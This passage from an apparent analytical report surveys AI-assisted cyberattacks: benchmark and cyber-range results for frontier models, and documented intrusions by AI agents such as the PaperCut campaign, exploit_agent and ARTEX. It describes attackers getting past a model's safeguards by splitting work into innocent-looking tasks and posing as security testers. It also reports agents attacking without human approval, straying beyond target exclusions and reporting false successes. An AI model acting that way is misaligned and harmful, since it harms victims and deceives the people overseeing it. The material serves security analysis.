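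Better detection can also make exploitation appear to grow or speed up. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck published a large batch of CVEs for a medical records program on November 8, 2026 and immediately put vulnerable copies online in seven countries as decoys. The first attacks arrived the next day, and the decoys had recorded 1,053 by November 27. CISA had listed none of the program's flaws by early December. Without the decoys, the attacks might never have been discovered, or might have been discovered much later, which would have made the recorded delay between disclosure and exploitation far longer than a day. Baines describes the attackers' tools as "purpose-built (or AI-built)", which shows how hard it is to tell from the attacks who or what wrote the code.

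Public exploit code has increased too. *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Rapid7's finding that 76% more new flaws had such code in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Much of the posted code does not work, however. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's reviewers accepted about 45% of new exploits posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026, down from about 51% in the previous couple of years. They most often rejected projects because they contained no exploit at all, and next most often because the code was an AI-written fake. The growth in working exploits is therefore probably smaller than 76%, but any attacker can use them, with or without AI. AI may also have written some of the working code, so the increase in public exploits doesn't entirely rule out a role for AI.

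Flaws in content management systems, the programs that people use to run websites, may account for all the growth in VulnCheck's data. They made up 163 of the 884 exploited flaws in 2025 and about 165 of the 495 in the first half of 2026. If VulnCheck defined the category the same way both times, exploited flaws in all other software fell from about 360 per half-year to about 330. Many of the website flaws were in WordPress add-ons. Garrity links an earlier rise in exploited flaws, which began in 2024, to WordPress security companies starting to assign many more CVEs. The newer rise could have a similar cause, or attackers may have shifted toward websites.

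Direct evidence of attackers using AI covers few cases. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit was intended for a wide-scale attack, which Google may have prevented. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system that compared code from before and after patches, as Google had suspected attackers of doing. In Rapid7's third-quarter review, AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports the company tracked. Christiaan Beek, who leads the company's intelligence work, concluded that AI had caused an explosion in the discovery of vulnerabilities but not in their exploitation. The 8% is probably too low, since an exploit written with AI can look the same to the victim as any other. But the true share would have to be far higher for AI-assisted attackers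 to be behind most of the growth that Google recorded.

The modest rise in zero-days also has several possible explanations. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that either AI is not yet good enough to find many significant zero-days, or attackers are finding them and keeping them hidden, which he considered less likely. The PHP flaws are evidence against the first explanation, because two different models found them within days. Criminals may also have little reason to search for zero-days while millions of machines lack fixes for known flaws. Allodi and Massacci's work-averse attacker would behave this way.

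Researchers could narrow down the cause of the growth by looking separately at flaws that have no public exploit code. If attackers are using AI to turn patches into exploits, they should be exploiting more of these flaws, and sooner. If they are mainly copying public code, the growth should be among flaws that have it. Such a study would need data from before capable AI agents existed, because some attackers have always written or bought exploits privately. VulnCheck (2026) found that about a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

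## Controlled tests of AI systems against software and networks

In a controlled test, researchers choose the model, the harness and the target, and they can see everything the agent did. The owner of a hacked server, by contrast, usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI model wrote the exploit. Controlled tests measure what AI systems can do, but not how often attackers will use these abilities. In most of them, an agent tries to find unknown flaws in real software, write exploits for known flaws or take over a simulated network.

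### Finding unknown flaws

Anthropic's search for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview needed little human guidance. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet access.
2. The model ranks each source file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet may get a 5.
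3. Separate agents each take one file, starting with the highest-ranked. An agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to check.
4. The agent reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that triggers it.
5. Another copy of the model reviews each report and filters out trivial flaws.

Researchers can easily check reports of memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't access, because a standard tool detects these errors as the program runs. The model Claude Opus 4.6 reported 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, all of them real. Logic errors are harder to confirm. If a login page lets someone in without a password, the program doesn't crash, so a person or a model has to judge whether it did something wrong.

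Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. Security experts reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The reviewers received only the flaws that already looked most serious, so this figure does not show how reliable the model's reports are in general. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave only selected companies and open-source developers access to the model, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar models. When the project began, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws.

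The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The flaw lets anyone crash a machine remotely but doesn't give them access to it. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000, although it also produced several dozen other findings. An attacker who wanted one serious OpenBSD flaw would therefore have to budget for the whole search.

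Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, even though researchers had run conventional fuzzers on the library heavily for years. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and records which slice each part of the frame belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". If a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them has that number, so the program can't distinguish it from the "no slice yet" marker and writes outside its memory. Normal videos have only a few slices per frame, and a fuzzer's random changes are very unlikely to produce so many. A model that reads the code can find the conflict without needing such a file.

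This flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. The comparison is also one-sided, because it covers what fuzzers missed but not what the model missed.

In June 2026 the security company depthfirst searched FFmpeg again with its own agent. *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* (Lin, 2026) reports 21 flaws, some of them 15 to 20 years old, found for about $1,000, or just under $50 each. It gives the cost of the earlier search as $10,000, but Carlini and colleagues did not say how many flaws they found for that amount, so the costs per flaw are not comparable. The second search is still a rough test of whether flaws run out, because depthfirst should have found very little if Mythos Preview had found nearly everything. However, Anthropic may have already reported some of the 21 privately, so the number of new flaws could be smaller.

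Finding a flaw is often easier than exploiting it. Anthropic ran its models once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. An attacker can tolerate such a low success rate if attempts are cheap.

The model found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and, within several hours, wrote an exploit that gave full control of a server from anywhere on the internet. It also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but had not exploited any of them after several thousand scans. It succeeded on Linux only when it started with an ordinary user's access, often by combining two to four flaws.

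Newer models still have this limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that OpenAI's model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

### Writing exploits for known flaws

In a 2024 study by Richard Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions, while two conventional scanners exploited none. Models took longer to succeed at harder tasks. When the security company Forescout tested about 50 models in early 2025, 93% failed the harder of its two exploit-writing tasks.

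Results improved sharply in 2026. In an Anthropic experiment, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. In another test, Mythos Preview received a list of 100 known Linux flaws, chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those.

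Earlier benchmarks, such as CyberGym, mostly tested whether a model could reproduce a known flaw, for example by making the program crash. But attackers rarely aim to crash a program. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer benchmarks that require a model to gain control of the program.

ExploitBench tests AI models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, much as an attacker would after an update comes out. A program checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. It repeats the more advanced checks with data in different places in memory, so an exploit that relies on one fixed address fails. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that level on any flaw with the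 same harness, though one did so on two flaws with a private harness.

ExploitGym is broader, covering 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source programs. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to break in and retrieve a secret. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in another 69 cases without using the intended flaw. These cases aren't scored as successes, but an attacker would count them, and including them raises the model's success rate from 17% to 25%.

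These benchmarks test turning a crash into control, which automatic exploit generation mostly left to people in 2008. ExploitGym provides the input that triggers the crash, so it tests only this harder part. Its two-hour limit is much shorter than Errata Security's benchmark of 24 hours for skilled people. However, these results come from a version of the test with some of the usual defences switched off.

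By autumn 2026 ExploitBench had become too easy, with OpenAI reporting a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The score may be lower on the rebuilt version because models learn about older flaws, and sometimes about exploits for them, from their training data. The recent flaws may also be harder.

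Memorization is unlikely to explain all the earlier success. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview wrote a much more reliable exploit than the public ones. It used an approach that one of the benchmark's creators had considered and dismissed as too complex. Reliability matters to attackers because they may get only one try at a target.

The 39% is more relevant than the 100% to the threat model in which attackers exploit patched flaws faster, because they want exploits for recent fixes. The 39% probably understates the danger to ordinary software, because browsers have some of the strongest defences of any program, and the software on a small company's web server is usually much easier to exploit.

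### Taking over a simulated network

A model can do well on separate hacking tasks and still fail at an attack that combines them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's short expert-level tasks. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to plan and carry out a whole attack.

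The institute's range The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute scores each run by how many steps the agent completes. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

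According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of the model finished both ranges. It succeeded on The Last Ones six times, up from three, but with so few runs the improvement could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
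| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy, the hardest of these ranges, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a weak route for the agent to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Windows networks for office work, administration and research, with protected internal traffic and software that automatically blocks known attacks. The agent started on one machine, with no passwords, and succeeded if it obtained a secret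 that gave it administrator control of the research network.

The institute had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

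Besides applying known techniques, the agents formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired tools as they went. Earlier automation could not do this. NotPetya, for example, could only try its built-in exploits and the passwords it found in memory.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. A more serious limit is that all twelve runs attacked the same network, Zero Energy. They show that the model can solve that network reliably, but it might not find a route through others with equally good security.

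Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on the same company would have been:

- The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against helping with hacking.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked the latest security updates.
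- A set-up error let the agent disguise its connections as internal traffic. It could therefore reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's public-facing machines.

Because of the set-up error, Zero Energy mainly tests what an agent can do after gaining entry. The institute described the agent's starting position as "assumed compromise", meaning that the agent started as if it already had a foothold. The next version will test attacks from outside and inside separately.

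Other conditions made the task harder, or at least kept the models from showing their full ability. The agents had no internet access. A larger budget, a better harness or occasional human advice might have improved the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for such reasons.

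### What an attack costs

In the example from the discussion of threat models, a successful attack brings in $10,000 and a skilled person breaks even at a success rate of 20%. With the same payoff, an attacker who spends the median of $168 per attempt breaks even at 1.7%. However, the $168 covers only the use of the model. A criminal also has to get into the network, keep access to the model and turn the result into money.

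Comparisons with human costs are rougher because most of the human figures are estimates. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which would cost $1,200 at the $60 an hour that professionals cost in the 2025 test on a university network. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a harder network for about a seventh of that. The difference in speed is much larger on some tasks. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned, which the institute thought might take an expert 12 hours.

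The university test is still better evidence on this point, even though its models are now old, because people and agents attacked the same real machines. Thesis9 points out that the people who spent five months on Zero Energy were building the network, not attacking it. Some news coverage had contrasted those five months with GPT-6.2 Astra's five hours.

### From a test to a real attack

In these ranges, nobody disconnected machines or locked accounts, as security staff can when they notice an intrusion. Agents also lost no points for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who cautioned that the Zero Energy result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

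Stealth has improved much less than other skills. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%.

But speed can partly make up for a lack of stealth. Suppose an attack takes *T* hours and defenders need *D* hours on average to notice and stop it, with the same chance of doing so in every hour. The chance that the attack finishes first is

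*e*<sup>−*T*/*D*</sup>

If *D* is 24 hours, an attack as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run finishes in time in 17% of cases. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run does so in 53% of cases, and one as long as its fastest run in 80%. At median speed, the newer model would therefore succeed about three times as often as the older one without being any quieter. This assumes that a faster attack does not set off more alarms per hour, which it might. If defenders cut *D* to eight hours, the 53% falls to 15%.

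Real networks also differ from ranges in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. Companies commonly have cloud services, staff who might fall for a trick and forgotten old machines, none of which Zero Energy had. These give an attacker more to search through but also more ways in. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. An attacker also does not have to take over any particular network. Breaking into the weakest 50 of 1,000 companies may be enough, but a model that could do only that might well score zero on a hard range.

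Attackers who use a commercial model also have to get past its safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of at least one success. But an agent carrying out a 15-hour attack needs the model to comply throughout, and repeated attempts give OpenAI more opportunity to notice the account. OpenAI also offers approved security professionals a version that refuses less often, so the safeguards depend partly on whether the company approves the right people.

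OpenAI has nevertheless given both Astra models its highest risk rating for hacking, "Critical". A model qualifies if it can develop zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The AI Security Institute considers Zero Energy evidence of the second ability. The rating describes the model's capability, not the danger from the public version with safeguards on.

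Ranges also do not test whether an attacker can make money. An agent that takes over the simulated research network has finished its task, while a criminal would still have to find valuable files and sell them or collect a ransom. One benchmark comes closer to measuring profit because it uses smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and breaking into one can yield money directly.

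Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited since the start of 2026, giving each model eight attempts per contract. In simulation, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. The total depends heavily on a few contracts that held large sums, and real thieves would also have to launder the money. Because all 12 contracts had already been robbed, the total does not measure additional harm from AI. The result suggests, however, that criminals who steal cryptocurrency can skip much of the work that makes other intrusions hard to profit from.

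### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. Safeguards trained into these models are often easy to remove. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

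GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. It is less certain of the range result because it had fewer ranges than short tasks.

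If the gap between open-weight and closed models stays the same, open-weight models should match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects this during 2027. But the institute measured the gap using closed models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the large improvement those two made.

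Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker, however, and on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models even when it came out. An attacker with many possible victims might still prefer it, because the $168 spent on one run on Zero Energy would pay for DeepSeek V4-Pro to attempt about 140 networks.

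An AI system that does poorly on a cyber range may still be able to break into a company with weak security. The PaperCut agents that took over whole Windows networks also ran on a DeepSeek model.

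## Documented intrusions run by or with AI agents

Reports of real intrusions cover conditions that controlled tests leave out, such as victims with their own defences and attackers who want something from them. The most detailed reports concern the PaperCut campaign of August 31 to September 2, 2026, which two security companies investigated. GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker's server since early July, when the attacker was using it against other makers' products. Blackpoint Cyber stopped an attack on a PaperCut server, traced it to that server's address and found the attacker's working files open to anyone on the internet.

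### The PaperCut campaign

The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started with an empty workspace four days after PaperCut's warning. GreyNoise's timeline gives these stages, in Universal Time:

- August 31, 14:44: The agents downloaded the warning and both versions of the program, and searched for exploits that others had published.
- 16:04: The agents asked the attacker for permission to continue. Five minutes later they had built a tool that could check many servers at once.
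- 16:35: They set up a practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server.
- 18:39: They ran code on a real victim's server, in Australia, 3 hours 55 minutes after starting.
- 21:00: They had domain administrator control at the same organisation.
- September 1, 08:30: Hundreds of agents began the main campaign. They entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.
- 23:12: The total had passed 223 servers.
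- September 2, 15:45: They entered the last of at least 440 servers, at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

The campaign was much slower overall than its opening burst. The agents took more than 31 hours to enter all 440 servers, which would have taken about 17 minutes at the opening rate of 11 break-ins every 26 seconds.

Most break-ins did not progress far. GreyNoise counted how many servers reached each stage, and its breakdowns by country and by industry add up to the same totals.

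| Stage | Servers | Share of all 440 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ran code on the server | 440 | 100% | |
| Agents took passwords or other login details | 280 | 64% | 64% |
| Agents took secrets stored by Windows or its network | 147 | 33% | 53% |
| Agents gained domain administrator control | 12 | 2.7% | 8% |

The last row may be off by one, because the timeline places the first case of domain administrator control in Australia, while the breakdown by country shows none there.

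The attacker left many of the victims alone for days, so the 2.7% does not measure the agents' success rate. Where the agents gained full control, they took between 5 and 144 minutes. They used three routes, all of which depended on an existing weakness. On some networks they stole an administrator's login details from the PaperCut server, much as NotPetya had stolen login details automatically in 2017. On others they used Windows flaws from 2021 that the victim had never patched. On the rest, PaperCut already ran with full control of the network, so the agents only had to add an account.

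A script could have done much of this work. Blackpoint describes a program that attacked up to 200 targets at a time and retried failures for up to 100 rounds. Other scripts checked which servers were reachable and which stages were complete. Once written, these programs needed no AI to run. When the agents' own exploit proved unreliable, they also used a PaperCut module for Metasploit, a widely used public collection of exploits that attackers without AI can use too.

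The agents' adaptation mattered most between runs. One file sorted 291 failures by cause:

| What went wrong | Targets |
|---|---|
| The attack seemed to work, but the expected output never appeared | 161 |
| Code ran, but the agents could not create an administrator account | 60 |
| PaperCut rejected the change to its settings | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

The agents then divided the group of 60 further. Some servers had denied permission, others could not reach their Windows network, and seven did not run Windows at all. Each problem needed a different fix, so retrying the same attack would have failed again. When the agents noticed that several unfinished targets accepted only encrypted connections, they changed the shared code, and the next run completed eight more.

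The agents sometimes broke their own work. One fix disappeared when they added a new feature, and a later check restored it. The queue still held 398 targets on September 3, of which 367 had failed or were incomplete. Blackpoint concludes that AI mainly reduced the human effort needed to keep the campaign going, and that the techniques were familiar.

The two companies describe the attacker's role differently. GreyNoise told SC Media that "the overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint says the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation, because nothing it recovered shows a model choosing and compromising hundreds of targets without human involvement. Both accounts can be right, since the agents may have done nearly all the tasks while the attacker set the goal, gave permission, stopped a long scan and decided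 which victims deserved more attention.

The agents also appeared to depart from their instructions. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa, but the agents broke into 20 servers in eight of them. Nine of the servers were in South Africa, where the agents also gained domain administrator control at one organisation. GreyNoise does not know why the agents broke into servers in excluded countries. Blackpoint found that the list changed during the campaign, and that the agents were later told to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers. The attacker's scripts merged several target lists and looked up each address in a downloaded database of countries. An unfiltered list or a wrong database entry could have let these servers through without any agent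 disobeying.

Schools and other educational organisations ran 204 of the 440 servers, probably because many of PaperCut's customers are in education. The harm to victims remains unclear, and GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, install ransomware or pass the access to someone else.

### A program that turns fixes into attacks

The PaperCut agents studied one fix on someone's instructions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, announced that agent-run attacks had crossed a "significant threshold". Its leading example was exploit_agent, a program designed to study one fix after another, which Google found on a server that its operator had left exposed.

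Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a program that connects to several language models, some run by AI companies and some on the attacker's own machines. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a fix to look for the flaw, then drafts an exploit and runs it without requiring a person to approve the attack. Comments in the program's settings were in Russian, and Google's data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

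The server also held data stolen from victims, which shows that the operator had gone beyond experimenting. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many organisations were affected, name them or identify the operator. Google also did not explicitly establish that an exploit from exploit_agent was used to steal the data. The server held password-guessing scripts too, which could have given the operator access without AI. A comment in the settings described the system as a "pilot", so it may have been new when Google found it.

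Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee made a stronger claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling this the first case Google had identified in which an attacker automated the whole sequence "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Her claim may rest on evidence that Google has not published. The published details are enough to conclude that someone built a system to attack without human approval and that its operator had real victims. The headline of TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* goes further by treating these two facts as one event.

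Vanderlee also expects such campaigns' wider reach to make up for lower success rates. That follows from the profit condition if agents make each attempt cheap enough. Faulty exploits are also a smaller problem for exploit_agent's operator than for defenders. Help Net Security reports that after the PHP fixes of October 2026, hundreds of nonworking exploits appeared online and security staff had to check them. An attacker's program can run a draft exploit against a victim and see whether it works.

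Every flaw that exploit_agent derives from a fix is an n-day, so a victim that has installed the fix is safe from that exploit. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed problems, with much greater speed and scale.

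### An unknown flaw exploited with AI's help

Google's only named example of an AI-developed zero-day, disclosed on May 11, 2026, was a criminal group's exploit for a popular open-source, web-based program for managing servers. The exploit let the group bypass two-factor authentication. The case did not involve an agent attacking by itself.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), Google had high confidence that AI had helped criminals find a zero-day flaw and write the exploit for it. The code contained an invented severity score, detailed help menus and explanatory comments like those in programming tutorials. Google ruled out its own Gemini model as the AI used.

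These signs are good evidence that a model wrote much of the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the exploit. But the type of flaw supports Google's view. It was a logic error, a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which ordinary security tools rarely detect. Language models can detect such errors by comparing what the code does with what its developers seem to have intended.

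The criminals planned to use the exploit widely, but mistakes in their implementation probably hindered them, and Google told the program's makers about the flaw. No victims are known. The exploit bypassed the second authentication factor, but an attacker would still have needed the password. Even a working version would therefore have been less dangerous than the PaperCut flaws, which let attackers in without logging in.

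The case is therefore evidence that criminals have obtained a zero-day with AI's help, but not that such zero-days cause harm. Hultquist thought there were probably many more that nobody had traced to AI. That is plausible, since a more careful group could have removed the comments and the invented score. But nobody can count such cases if the code has no signs of AI authorship.

### Six hundred firewalls and no new flaw

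In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. The attacker needed no software flaw because the devices' management pages were open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second proof of identity.

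In 2016, Mirai did something very similar to this part of the attack on about a thousand times as many devices. AI's contribution came before and after entry, when the attacker used several commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and work out how to move further into victims' networks. Amazon judged the attacker's own technical skill to be limited, but the attacker still gained control of several organisations' Windows networks and targeted their backup systems, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting files.

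When a target had installed its updates and closed unnecessary services, the AI-written plans tended to fail and the attacker moved on to another target. Herley's account of cybercrime predicts this behaviour from anyone who can choose among many victims. The attacker's reliance on easier targets also limits what the case shows about uplift. The attacker's notes and tools suggest that AI helped a low-skilled hacker do the work that followed entry, but Amazon could not observe how far the same person would have got without AI.

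### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the first widely discussed case of AI agents carrying out most of an intrusion. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical makers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

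Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to exploiting it. The agents looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords, searched for valuable data and wrote up the results. They also reported successes that had not happened, such as obtaining login details that did not work, so a person had to check the results.

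Several security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could look for in their own records. The attackers used ordinary open-source tools and breached few of the 30 targets. Anthropic also first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Some critics suspected that the company was advertising its model's abilities.

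These objections weaken the estimate of autonomy more than the claim that the campaign took place. A share such as 80% to 90% depends on what counts as a unit of work. If an agent makes 5,000 requests and a person makes five decisions, the person did 0.1% of the actions, but the campaign would stop without those decisions. Blackpoint and GreyNoise seemed to disagree over PaperCut for a similar reason.

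Later cases make earlier reports of intrusions run by AI agents more credible. SiliconANGLE describes a group linked to China that ran agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform with little human oversight. The agents chose their next tool based on what they had learned, although Google described them only as probing these targets.

### ARTEX and the difference between a target and a victim

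Attackers no longer have to build such a system themselves. The FBI warned on November 13, 2026 that various attackers had been using ARTEX, the open-source framework also found on Amazon's decoys, since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that an anonymous developer released it in July. ARTEX connects its agents to whichever model the user chooses. The attackers' installations that the FBI analysed usually used a Chinese model, most often one of DeepSeek's Flash models. These were capable and fairly cheap, and did not visibly refuse to carry out an attack presented as a security test.

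The developer withdrew ARTEX in October because of the abuse, but copies and a paid edition remain available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages open to the internet. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* cautions that this number does not show how many belonged to criminals.

Reports of ARTEX attacks often confuse targets with victims. In October, attackers used ARTEX in an attack that passed through ConnectWise, whose backup service other businesses use. IBTimes UK reports that the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that they had entered, about 7% of those targeted. Infosecurity Magazine, however, describes the attack as giving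 access to more than 2,250 systems.

Accounts of Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ just as much. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites CrowdStrike as saying that about 140 targets were breached in 11 days. iAfrica, also citing CrowdStrike, reports that more than 200 organisations were targeted and at least nine compromised. The two may count different things, such as single systems and whole organisations. In both campaigns, the larger victim count is about 15 times the confirmed one. The confirmed counts are minimums, so the real totals could lie anywhere between the two.

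An attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code agents together to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean banks. South Korean police also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The group took about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX.

The FBI says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets. The known cases are weak evidence for this. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, and Vapor Panda also works in espionage, so both probably had skilled members before ARTEX existed. The arrested South Koreans would be a better test only if they had little skill before they began.

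ARTEX is particularly good at finding weaknesses in systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, staff apps and old services. This fits Zhuo and colleagues' argument that obscure software loses its protection once searching it takes little effort.

ARTEX also sends a lot of traffic that could set off alarms, but some attacks went from target selection to privileged access in under three hours. Under the formula used for the cyber ranges, a three-hour attack finishes before defenders stop it in 88% of cases if they take an average of 24 hours to detect and stop an attack, and in 69% if they take an average of eight hours. The extra traffic shortens that response time only if someone is monitoring the alarms.

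ARTEX is one of several such programs. TechRadar reports that Google confirmed attackers had used two others, CAIRN and PentAGI, against real targets. TechRadar also reports that one attacker used a modified PentAGI to probe many Asian organisations from August to early October.

Attackers do not always pay for the models that run these programs. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders ran AI models on a victim's cloud account, with charges that sometimes passed $100,000 in a day. Resellers then offer the stolen access for between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens, the pieces of words that AI companies bill for. High prices for the best models therefore do little to keep criminals from using them.

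### The cases side by side

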